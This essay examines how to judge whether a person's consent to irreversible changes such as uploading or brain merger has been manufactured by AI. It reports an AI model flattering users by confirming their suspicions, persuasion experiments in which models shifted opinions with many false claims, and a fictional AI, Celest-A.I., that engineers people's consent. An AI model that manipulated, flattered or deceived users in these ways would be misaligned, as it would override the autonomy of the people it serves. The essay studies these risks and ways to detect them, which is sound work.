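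In these conversations, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing, often in capitals, with what they already suspected. It seldom invented facts. Some users built a larger theory on each "CONFIRMED" and returned for further confirmation. Others asked Claude to write messages to lovers and relatives, sent them word for word, and later wrote that "it wasn't me". Anthropic stresses that these users were not passive victims. They asked Claude to judge and decide for them, and Claude did so.

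When someone checks whether Ruth understands the upload, an AI could write her explanation for her, with a few hesitations to make it sound like her. The person testing her would have to talk to her when she can't use the AI.

Severe attachment appeared in about one conversation in 1,200. Some users gave the AI a name, kept anniversaries with it, and wrote files so that it would "remember" their life together. Conversations with more attachment had more potential for disempowerment, but attachment may not be the cause, since loneliness could lead to both. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone over time. If Owen's attachment grew over two years and changed his mind about merger, this method would miss it.

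### Why a high rating is weak evidence of consent

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. This was true whether the potential disempowerment concerned the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

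Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often because they said they regretted it. But when users had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it, their ratings stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it.

Suppose a clinic surveys its customers about its AI adviser and treats a high score as evidence that they chose freely. If people at the clinic behave like Claude's users, an adviser that flattered them would score better than one that made them think. A judge could still learn from a complaint by Owen that something had gone wrong, but she would learn much less from his approval, particularly if he approved because the adviser had confirmed a mistaken belief about merger. Asking him again after the merger wouldn't solve this, because he might still hold that belief.

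A more innocent explanation is that people may be more grateful for help with a personal problem than for help with a spreadsheet, although the pattern was similar across topics. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less compliant answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that many people may really want to defer to someone. More's principle of self-direction allows this as long as the person is free to stop. A user who knowingly lets an AI plan her week has given up less than it seems if she can stop next Monday, but she couldn't back out of an irreversible merger.

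Developers often train AI models with a preference model, which scores answers according to what people tend to prefer. If people prefer disempowering answers, this training might make AI models more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and let a standard preference model choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from did not make its choices much more or less disempowering.

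In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### What a short conversation can change

Researchers can decide at random who talks to a persuasive AI and who doesn't. This lets them find out what people would have thought without the AI, which transcripts can't show.

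*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiments. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted ratings by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to use facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than a point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

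The models persuaded people mainly by making a large number of checkable claims, many of them wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it said more false things without becoming significantly more persuasive. So an AI that never said anything false could presumably still shift Owen's opinion a lot by giving him thirty true points in favour of merger and two against, though the experiments didn't test a truthful but one-sided AI.

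People are also poor at noticing when an AI is wrong. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the same experiments, the AI beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for them. Coaching didn't close the gap, which disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. If Ruth's brother texted her to talk her out of uploading, he would be up against an AI that could write 300 words before he finished his first sentence. He might still persuade her, because he has known her all his life, whereas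 the human persuaders in the experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants about the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. If Owen can merge the same afternoon he talks to the AI, he will decide before the effect has had time to fade. If he had to wait ten months, much of it might fade, but he would probably go on talking to the AI, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

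### From opinions to signatures

A judge who looks for changes in Owen's opinions could miss the most important influence, which is on his actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

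The researchers found no sign of a correlation between how much each version of the AI changed opinions and how much it raised signing. Giving people facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt based on "implementation intentions", which are plans for when and how to act, raised signing by 21.2 points, and a combination of all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

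Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. So if Owen already half wants to merge, the AI may not have to convince him that merger is good. It could get him to make an appointment by asking which day suits him and whether someone can feed his cat, and his opinion of merger might not change.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did. In the experiments with expert persuaders, one group of participants talked either to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Each participant could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

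Other evidence suggests that AI has less influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 participants, in which those making the decision entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they decided to give. This may be because the AI was there to advise, whereas in the petition and Save the Children experiments it had instructions to persuade. The larger sum may also have made people more careful. Both explanations would be mildly good news for Owen, provided that nobody has instructed his AI to persuade him to merge.

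### How close this comes to an operation

Signing a petition takes a minute, and most of these people were paid volunteers in online surveys. Agreeing to an irreversible change to one's own brain is a very different decision, though two smaller studies come somewhat closer to it.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short chats changed how people judged moral questions, and that the change was still there about two weeks later. Moral values matter here because merger might change them, and they would also affect whether someone chose it. The researchers recruited only 54 participants, all young and healthy, at the University of Hong Kong, and didn't test whether the new judgements affected any real decision.

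*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covered public policy, finance and health, appears to be the experiment closest to a medical choice. In one condition, the model had explicit instructions to manipulate. The results are ratios relative to a control group, so 1 means no difference. On health, the ratio was 1.42 for reversing a belief (plausible range 1.11 to 1.82), 1.07 for what people said they would do, and 1.16 for what they did with money. The ranges for the last two included 1, so there may have been no effect on behaviour. The effects in finance were much larger, at 3.44 for reversed beliefs and 1.52 for money, and the range for money did not include 1.

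So manipulation changed some beliefs about health without clearly changing what people did. People may be more careful with their health than with their money, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. Either way, the result is weak evidence about decisions to have brain surgery. Researchers may never test those directly, because ethics committees are unlikely to let them manipulate people into a real operation.

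The existing results may overstate or understate the danger to Owen. He would think harder about merger than about a petition, and his friends would give him their opinions. But he might talk to the AI for years instead of nine minutes, with no earlier patients to check its claims against.

### Values that change without anyone noticing

Years of ordinary use could also change what Owen cares about without his noticing or anyone intending it, even if the AI never mentioned merger. Suppose the AI plans his week and always puts first whatever saves the most time. After two years, he sees a long lunch with his father as a wasted afternoon, and merger has begun to look attractive because it would save a great deal of time.

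In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss autonomy within a particular area, such as someone's profession. They argue that this autonomy depends on both skill and the capacity to form values that are really one's own, and warn that AI advice can gradually shift those values. They propose giving the AI a carefully specified role, helping users reflect on what they do, and building in "defeater mechanisms". In philosophy, a defeater is a reason to stop trusting a belief.

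Aboodi (2025) objected to this. According to Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez's 2026 reply, *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Aboodi accepts that such shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but denies that they are a problem in themselves. Ordinary life gives Aboodi's view some support. People who move to a new city or marry into a new family often end up with different values and can't say when it happened. If a new wife had made Owen impatient with long lunches, his father might be hurt, but few people would say that Owen's new values weren't his own.

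Buijsman and colleagues reply that a change a person hasn't perceived can alienate him from his own identity, and that designers need to account for this. Their view seems better if self-direction is part of the test, because Owen can't control a change he doesn't know about. But it still needs a way to distinguish alienation from ordinary growth. If someone showed Owen how he used to spend his Sundays, his dismay would be some evidence of alienation, but if he didn't mind, it would be harder to say what had gone wrong.

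If Aboodi is right, a judge only has to look for a manipulator, but if Buijsman and colleagues are right, she also has to compare what Owen cares about now with what he cared about before. They describe the evidence for unnoticed shifts as "emerging". The Claude study found no sign that anyone's value judgements had actually been distorted, but it relied on users reporting this themselves, so it could not detect changes they hadn't noticed.

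Aboodi's other objection is that only WEIRD cultures (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) worry about authenticity and autonomy in this way. Buijsman and colleagues had singled out other cultures as especially at risk, because language models tend to reflect American values. For example, a woman whose family has always decided about operations together might, after a year of talking to an AI, think the decision is hers alone and sign the clinic's form without telling anyone. A judge using the consent test might take this as self-direction, even though the AI had taught her the values the test favours.

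## Telling a person's own choice from a manufactured one

*Friendship Is Optimal*, a late-2012 story by the writer Iceman, is about an AI that may upload people only if they agree. Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety, according to the fan wiki TV Tropes. Hanna, who runs a games company, builds the AI to manage an online world based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. She gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI, Celest-A.I., appears to players as a cartoon princess. It invents uploading because it can satisfy people more completely inside the game than outside, but Hanna's rules require their consent and forbid coercion.

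Celest-A.I. obeys the rules, and nearly everyone uploads. Many of the first to go are terminally ill. Celest-A.I. persuades David, who is lonely, by playing on his failures with women. Lars, who helps sell the game and thinks ponies are for girls, gets drunk on a single virtual beer. The story suggests Celest-A.I. put a lot of alcohol into his blood to make him easier to persuade. As people with essential jobs leave, life outside gets worse, which gives everyone else another reason to follow. The last man on Earth never agrees, but he dies, and Celest-A.I. turns the planet into computers.

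Lars complains that arranging events so that people upload amounts to coercing them. Celest-A.I. replies that this isn't coercion under the definition it has. After a miserable first month as a pony, Lars learns that Celest-A.I. could alter his mind, with his consent, so that he enjoys being one. He asks why it didn't arrange events so that he would want the change, and Celest-A.I. stares at him until he realises that it did.

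*MLP*, an essay on the cartoon and its fans, reports that readers split about evenly over whether the story shows a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. A process test should be able to explain what was wrong with how Lars got there without settling that disagreement, which an end-state test would have to do.

### Why a consent rule becomes a target

Hanna's rule would work well for a clinic that asked once and accepted the answer, but Celest-A.I. has a reason to keep trying after a refusal. If an uploaded person is worth V to it, and a plan has probability p of getting that person to say yes, the plan is worth p × V. Anything that raises p makes the plan better, so consent becomes something for Celest-A.I. to produce.

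The simplest way to manufacture a choice is to keep asking. TV Tropes points out that Celest-A.I. keeps trying however often someone refuses, and that a single yes counts even if the person says it in anger. If Lars had a 1 in 200 chance of giving in on any one day, independent of the other days, he would have about an 84% chance of giving in within a year (1 − 0.995³⁶⁵).

His yes would also stop being evidence of what he wants. Suppose that at an ordinary clinic, 90% of the people who would, on reflection, want to upload say yes, and so do 10% of those who wouldn't. Someone in the first group is then nine times as likely to say yes as someone in the second. If an AI can get a yes from 99% of the first group and 97% of the second, that ratio falls to about 1.02, and a judge learns almost nothing from a yes.

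Hanna could require customers to be sober and well informed, and limit Celest-A.I. to one request a year. These rules would have helped Lars. But she can forbid only the methods she thinks of, and the AI would plan around the new rules as it did around the old ones.

Readers have argued about whether a better rule could stop this. One thought an AI could fairly change Lars's mind by giving him new facts or moral arguments, or by pointing out that his preferences conflict, but not by humming a tune that happens to overwrite one of his preferences. Another replied that a capable AI wouldn't need the tune. Nobody's preferences are fully consistent, and the AI could use these inconsistencies to change his preferences one at a time, as a player in a word puzzle gets from COLD to WARM by way of CORD, CARD and WARD.

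If the second reader is right, a judge could inspect every step and find nothing wrong, so she would have to look at who was controlling the route.

### Daniel, Elsa and jazz

Nora Ammann's 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, focuses on this distinction. Ammann argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about. Similarly, whether a government is legitimate is a separate question from whether its policies are good. Ammann avoids asking whether the new values are better, because the change also alters the standard the person would use to judge them.

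Her main examples are two people who come to love jazz. Daniel dozes through a concert a friend takes him to, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and eventually he loves the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it.

Daniel and Elsa end up with the same new taste, so the taste can't explain why Elsa's case seems worse. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any time. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult then undermined her ability to do any of this.

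Daniel's suspicion is what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, one that rests on a value the person can't yet fully grasp. So Owen can direct his own move towards merger without knowing what merged life is like, provided that he began with an inkling of his own and can turn back if it proves wrong.

Ammann's third case is harder to judge. A video site keeps showing Finley clips about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Finley had no earlier inkling of an interest in jazz, and the site showed the clips mainly to make money, but nobody used force or drugs. Ammann puts this case between the other two. Much of the everyday influence that AI systems have on their users probably belongs there too.

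One commenter objected that a person sometimes has to give up the chance to turn back. Someone crossing a hanging bridge may be in more danger if she stops halfway. If she approves of the crossing, and a wiser, better-informed version of her would too, it seems acceptable even though she can't turn back. Ammann found this appealing, but doubted that each person has a single wiser version, or that anyone could know what that version would accept. The doubt seems justified, since the AI that scanned Ruth's neighbour in his sleep also relied on a prediction that he would approve.

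Ammann accepts that the criterion has a drawback. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone on Earth peaceful, unless the button somehow let each person direct the change. But Ammann thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse.

Another commenter argued that people want to keep their basic values, the ones they hold for their own sake, and should change only their ideas about how to serve them. Daniel, for example, always cared about beauty, and jazz was a new way to find it. If that were right, a judge could count any change in basic values as damage. But the commenter admitted that people are bad at telling their basic values from the rest. Almost any change can also look, afterwards, like a new way of serving an old value, so Elsa's cult could say that she too had always cared about beauty.

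Lars's case shows a more serious gap in Ammann's criterion. He could refuse every day, and for a long time he did, so he seems to have had the control that Elsa lost. But Celest-A.I. predicted his refusals and planned for them. If the outcome would have been the same whatever he chose, he didn't control it. A judge therefore has to ask what would have happened if he had chosen differently.

### Comparing a hundred histories

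Christiano and colleagues propose a way to tell a person's own choice from a manufactured one without relying on the AI to say whether it has manipulated anyone, because even an honest AI might have no useful answer. If Ruth asks why she changed her mind, the true explanation may involve causes that she has no concepts for and would regard as chance. She then can't use the AI's answer to tell random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons she wouldn't understand.

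They rely instead on manipulation being rare by default, since it happens only when someone chooses their actions very carefully. Their example is a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years after seeing it, a man decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. He can review his reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. But he could have seen many other advertisements, and beforehand he wouldn't have cared which. In almost all the lives where he saw a different one, he thinks a world full of paperclips would be pretty bad. That is a reason to distrust the conclusion he reached after seeing this one, even if nobody works out how it changed his mind.

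The same comparison could apply to Ruth's decision about uploading. Suppose there are 100 ways she could learn about it over the next month. She might meet the contented patient on Monday or Thursday, and the nurse might mention the failure rate before or after the tour. Ruth looks through the list in advance and finds all 100 equally acceptable. She would choose to upload in 6 of them and decline in the other 94, and the AI picked one of the 6.

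An AI that didn't care about the outcome would have had only a 6% chance of doing that. Suppose the judge began with a 10% suspicion that the AI was choosing histories in order to get a yes, and that such an AI would always succeed. Her suspicion should now be

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06) = 0.65

If Ruth chose to upload in 80 of the 100 histories, the same calculation would give only 0.12. The AI might still have wanted her to say yes, but she would probably have said it anyway.

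A low count matters even when nobody has manipulated Ruth. If the nurse shuffled the leaflets and by chance produced one of the 6 histories in which Ruth consents, her consent wouldn't be manufactured, but it would still depend on the order of the leaflets, so the judge should ask her to wait. An AI can also manufacture a refusal. If Ruth would upload in 80 histories and the AI picked one of the other 20 to keep humanity biological, the judge's suspicion of manipulation should rise from 10% to 36%.

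### When the rare history is the right one

The comparison can make a good argument look like manipulation. Ruth may decline in 94 histories because she wrongly believes that uploads can't hear music, and accept in the other 6 because an engineer happens to tell her that they can. Sound new ideas are often rare. A doctor in 1840, for example, would have come to wash his hands between patients in hardly any of his possible histories.

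A judge could allow for this by putting the engineer's information and the best reply to it into all 100 histories and counting again. If Ruth now uploads in 85 of them, the information itself probably convinced her. If the number is still 6, something else about those histories mattered, such as the engineer's timing or charm. This test would not catch a false claim that Ruth could not check, because such a claim might convince her in all 100 histories too.

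Unusual conditions can also be the ones in which people think clearly. Christiano and colleagues give the example of air that slowly drives people mad. An AI that imagined many possible atmospheres would find that people lost their minds in most of them, with ordinary air an exception. If it went by the majority of cases, it would treat madness as the right conclusion and sanity as the anomaly to be explained.

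They would therefore let a good argument outweigh the average, such as the argument that a particular situation is most like those humans are adapted to. They would not accept the argument that a situation is what would have happened by default, because other clever agents may already be manipulating the default. So if Ruth thinks clearly only after a night's sleep and a talk with her brother, the judge should give more weight to the few histories that include both. The argument from adaptation is much less useful for an upload who is considering a further change, since uploads have not long been adapted to any conditions.

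Someone also has to draw up the list, and an AI could bias the result toward a yes by filling it with small variations on the 6 histories that produce one. Ruth's opinion that the histories are equally acceptable might come from two years of talking to the AI. If the clinic's marketing department could be manipulating her too, the list has to include other things the marketers might have done. Christiano and colleagues say it is very unclear whether an AI could answer questions about options that other agents considered and rejected. They describe the whole idea as their current best guess and expect many complications in making it precise.

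Nobody can give Ruth 100 different months, so the count has to come from an AI's predictions about her. A clinic could get rougher evidence without such predictions by writing ten versions of its information session that independent reviewers consider equally fair, and giving each customer one at random. If 6% of the people who saw one version signed up and 80% of those who saw another did, the session would be affecting the decision far too much. The clinic still wouldn't know which customers had signed up because of the version they saw.

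### An evaluator the AI cannot reach

An AI that seeks people's approval can either give them a better future or make them easier to please. Christiano and colleagues worry that the second may be much easier, so they would separate the person who evaluates a future from the people who live in it.

Ruth has two possible futures. In one she uploads, and in the other she keeps her implant and her body. If the uploaded Ruth rates the upload, the AI can get a better rating by making her easily contented. It gains nothing from altering her if the rating comes instead from the Ruth who kept her body, who asks the AI what happens in the other future. Celest-A.I.'s method would fail this test because the happy pony who approves of the change to Lars's mind exists only as a result of that change.

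The rule removes one incentive but leaves another. The Ruth who stayed behind lives with the same AI, which could raise the upload's rating by making her admire uploading. So the judge would want an evaluator whom the AI hasn't shaped in either future, perhaps an old friend who has never used it.

But the people whom the AI can't reach may know the least. Ruth's friend has no idea what uploaded life is like, so she may rate it too low. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that the evaluator may have different preferences from everyone in the world she is evaluating. If the uploaded Ruth no longer cares about Schubert and doesn't miss him, but her friend counts that as a terrible loss, it isn't obvious which of them the AI should listen to.

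### Earlier preferences or later ones

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) looked for a rule that would settle such conflicts. They began with the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of decision-making in which an AI takes an action a, the world moves from state s to state s′, and the AI receives a reward R(s, a, s′). They added θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, so the reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′). The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so a person may rate the same event differently before and after the AI has influenced her. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no plan is best according to every cognitive state she could reach.

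Their simplest example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further showing at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about one-way changes. If a person's average rating after the change would be higher than the best average she could have without it, an AI that maximises the ratings she gives at each moment will always bring the change about, as long as it plans far enough ahead. Suppose merged Owen would rate each year at 10, and unmerged Owen rates each year at 3. If the annoyance of being persuaded lowers his ratings by a total of 50 points, the higher ratings after merger make up the loss in a little over seven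 years. The AI's calculation leaves out how Owen rates merged life now, even if he rates it at −5.

Making the AI more short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait pleases a reader at first and disappoints her later, so a system that ignores later effects is the most likely to recommend it.

The researchers compared eight rules for what an AI should aim to satisfy and found a flaw in each.

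| What the AI aims to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Her final preferences | Her earlier objections don't count, so the AI has even more freedom to influence her |
| Her initial preferences | The AI may lock them in, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
| The preferences she would have had without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her harmfully |
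| Her preferences at each moment, using only plans that don't alter how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Her preferences about the next step only | The AI is less useful, and may still manipulate her |
| One set of preferences that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the AI may still push her away from it |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, by doing at least as well as inaction on each | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

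The third rule fails in an example adapted from Parfit, though it seems like the natural way to protect someone from manipulation. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that follows this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still follows what he wanted at the start.

The last rule is the most cautious. A plan passes only if EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach, where EU_θ is expected value as the person would judge it in state θ. Merger fails, because the present Owen would rather stay as he is. Even Ruth's first implant would fail if some unlikely series of events could lead her to join a sect that forbids implants, because the plan must also be acceptable to her in that state.

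Carroll and colleagues also found that influence can seem good when a case is retold with the same mathematics. Bob's ratings could equally describe a man who dreads treatment for his drinking and is grateful for it afterwards. So someone who knows only who prefers what, and when, can't distinguish the treatment from the conspiracy theories. That supports the process view, since the judge also has to know how the preferences changed. But an AI can't work out from people's preferences alone which kinds of change are legitimate, so someone has to make that judgement.

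The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. Parents do this all the time, but they can't test a thousand ways of raising the same child and keep the one that makes her agree with them.

### Advisers that reason with people

An AI adviser could be built to reason with Owen instead of persuading him. Before the AI said anything, he would write down his reasons for and against merger. The AI would explain which of them it thought were mistaken and add others on both sides, marking them as its own. Owen could challenge the AI's objections and additions, and it would change its view if he had the better argument. At the end they would have a record of where each reason came from.

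If four of Owen's five reasons for merging came from the AI, the judge could ask him whether he would still want to merge without those four. His answer wouldn't show whether the four were bad reasons, since a good doctor also supplies most of a patient's reasons for having an operation.

The record might not show influence that came through questions. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates leads a boy to a geometrical result and insists that he is not teaching, only asking questions. Many readers have suspected that the questions supplied much of the answer. The AI could spend an hour on Owen's weakest reason for staying as he is and never ask about his best one. It could also lose a few arguments on purpose to gain his trust. According to TV Tropes, Celest-A.I. often lets people think they are winning when they are doing what it wants.

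A second AI might notice one-sided advice. Christiano and colleagues suggest that two powerful AIs could debate which future person someone should delegate to, and support their claims by questioning the AI that makes the predictions. If one adviser gave Owen thirty points in favour of merger, its opponent would have a reason to tell him the points against it.

But debate has its own bias. Christiano and colleagues think a sophisticated AI may be able to make a person uncertain about anything, though they hope methods such as debate can protect against this. If Owen stays as he is when in doubt, the AI arguing against merger only has to confuse him. Two AIs from the same developer may also share a mistake that neither would point out.

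Any adviser will influence Owen's decision. It has to mention one risk before another, and if it says nothing, he is left with the clinic's advertisements. Keeping to his existing values also influences him. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences he started with. It encourages his unhealthy ways of thinking, even though he would have come to question them. Ammann makes a similar point about George, whose AI assistant suggests only hobbies that fit what he already values. He may never discover one that would have changed him.

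A judge can ask for less than neutrality. The adviser should gain nothing from either answer, and it should help Owen just as well if he leans the other way. The first requirement rules out an adviser that the clinic owns, or one whose developers rewarded it for sign-ups. It also raises a question about training on human approval. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual version of this training to the rule that follows a person's final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it. They say that without special care, this training may teach a model to win approval by flattering people or hiding information.

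The second requirement is easier to test. Inspectors could pose as customers, half saying they lean toward merging and half saying they lean against it. The adviser would fail if it found good objections for only one group.

### What each check can catch

These checks look for different kinds of influence, so a judge would need several of them.

| Influence | Check most likely to catch it | How it could escape |
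|---|---|---|
| Drugs, pressure or endless requests | Could the person stop or change course? | The AI plans for every refusal |
| Carefully chosen information or timing | Would she choose the same in other acceptable histories? | The AI draws up the list of histories |
| Changes that make her approve afterwards | Does someone outside that future approve? | The AI has shaped the outsider too |
| True but one-sided advice | Does an opposing adviser raise what is missing? | Both advisers share a blind spot |

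The beer that Lars drank would fail Ammann's criterion, and the comparison of histories should catch the speech that persuaded David, if a different conversation would usually have left him unpersuaded. The emptying of the cities is harder to catch because, once it has happened, Lars lives in a half-deserted world in all 100 histories and might choose to upload in 95 of them. His choice would then count as his own, even though Celest-A.I. had made the alternatives worse. To catch this, the comparison has to go back to before people started leaving.

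Owen's case could go wrong in the same way without anyone planning it. Suppose he has used an AI every day for ten years, and would choose merger in 80% of the 100 histories open to him now. The judge then adds histories in which he never used one, and he chooses merger in only 6% of those. The AI may have given him the wish to merge, or an Owen who had never used one may not have understood what merger offered. The judge could learn more from people who had lived both with and without AI, but she might struggle to find any after another ten years.

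## Transformations that cannot be undone

Some manufactured choices will get past every check, and these matter more when the person can't go back. If Owen could merge on Monday and separate on Friday, he might lose only a week to a clever adviser. But if the merger is permanent, a decision he made in one afternoon binds him for the rest of his life, which could last centuries if merged people stop ageing.

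Ordinary decisions also bind people. A man who emigrates at 25 largely determines where he will live at 50 and what accent his children will have, but at 50 he can still resent the decision and say so. A permanent change to his values might prevent him from resenting it as well as from reversing it, so the person most entitled to complain might never do so.

### Approval before and approval after

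Suppose a clinic sells a permanent procedure that makes people content with whatever has happened to them, including the procedure itself. Tessa, who is tired of being anxious, reads about it for a year and then has it done. Her brother has never heard of it, but the AI performs it on him while he is under anaesthetic for a hernia operation. Tessa and her brother are both delighted when they wake up.

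A judge who asks only whether people approve afterwards has to pass both cases. Their approval is not evidence that the procedure was good for them, because they would have approved however badly it had harmed them.

Requiring approval beforehand separates Tessa from her brother, but it gives odd results elsewhere. A woman who asks for a merger and then regrets it for forty years passes the test, while a man fails it if he fought his family for months over his drinking, even though he is now glad that they won.

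The judge could require approval both before and after the change. The brother and the unhappy woman then fail, and Tessa passes. But Tessa was bound to approve afterwards, so the judge is relying entirely on what she wanted beforehand. The drinker still fails because, like the brother, he approved only afterwards.

The drinker's case differs because he could have gone on resenting his family, as some people in his position do. Later approval counts only if the person could still have disapproved. A judge can't check that by asking one contented patient, but she can look at a thousand of them. If none regrets the procedure, either it is exceptionally successful or it has removed their ability to feel regret. She could find out which by asking whether they regret anything else, such as a bad marriage or an expensive purchase.

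### The value of waiting

Take a simpler version of Owen's choice. Compared with staying as he is, merger would gain him 10 with probability 0.6 and lose him 12 with probability 0.4. If he merges now, he can expect

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

which is better than nothing. But suppose he can wait three years, at a cost of 1, and by then other people's experience will show which outcome he would get. He will merge only if the news is good, so he can expect

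0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

Waiting spares Owen an expected loss of 4.8 from a bad merger, so it is worthwhile if the delay loses him less than that. Economists call this kind of benefit option value. He gets it only because the merger is permanent, as the last row of the table shows.

| Owen's situation | Merge now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent merger, news always right | 1.2 | 5 |
| Permanent merger, news right 80% of the time | 1.2 | 2.84 |
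| Permanent merger, nothing to learn by waiting | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| He can undo a bad merger for a total loss of 2, news always right | 5.2 | 5 |

With these numbers, waiting is better if the news is accurate more than about 65% of the time.

The argument for waiting fails if Owen would learn nothing by it, which could happen in several ways. If merger is a transformative experience, he may have to go through it to find out what it is like for him. Or merger may work like Tessa's procedure, so that everyone who has had it recommends it. Owen would then have given up 1 to hear that merged people are happy, which he already expected. Everyone might also make the same calculation and wait for somebody else to go first.

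The people who go first will often be those who might die if they waited, and Ruth is one of them. Suppose her chances are the same as Owen's, and count dying without an upload as 0. If she has a probability d of dying before the news arrives, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − d) − 1. That is more than the 1.2 she would get by uploading now as long as d is below about 63%. So her failing heart doesn't automatically mean that she should hurry, although at 80, with three years to wait, it may well mean that.

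Ruth's choice depends more on what the loss of 12 represents. If a failed upload is a program with no experiences, she loses only the months she had left and has little reason to wait. A loss of 12 makes sense only if the outcome could be much worse than death, for example if the upload were permanently terrified and nobody outside noticed. She might therefore care less about the clinic's success rate than about whether someone could detect such an outcome and stop it.

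Owen would have to be careful about learning from Ruth's generation of customers, because a dying woman of eighty may be thrilled with an existence that a healthy man of forty would hate.

### How often people regret a permanent operation

Later approval can be meaningful when patients remain free to withhold it. Sterilisation, for example, is close to permanent but does not alter a woman's judgement.

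The largest of the studies considered here is the United States Collaborative Review of Sterilization, or CREST, which followed 11,232 women who had their tubes tied between 1978 and 1987, when they were aged 18 to 44. According to *Poststerilization regret* (1999), the chance that a woman would express regret at an interview within 14 years was 20.3% if she was 30 or younger at the operation and 5.9% if she was older. Other differences between the groups accounted for some of this gap, but after the researchers adjusted for them, the younger women's risk was still 1.9 times as high. A systematic review of 19 articles, *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), also found that women who were younger at sterilisation were more likely to regret it.

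Within the younger group, the 14-year figure also varied with timing. It was 22.3% for women who had the operation within a year of their youngest child's birth, and 8.3% for those who had it at least eight years after. This difference is weaker evidence for waiting than it seems, because nobody assigned women to wait, and those who had the operation later may have been surer of their families or their husbands.

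In the same data, among women of 30 or younger, those who had never given birth had the lowest rate of regret, at 6.3%, contrary to the common-sense expectation that they would be more likely to change their minds. More recent evidence points the other way. In *Desire for reversal after tubal sterilization in the United States, 2006–2023*, Chiang, Gariepy and colleagues (2026) analysed a national survey and found that childless women were much more likely than mothers to want a reversal in the years up to 2019. But fewer than 1% of the sterilised women in those years were childless, so a few women's answers could have produced the result.

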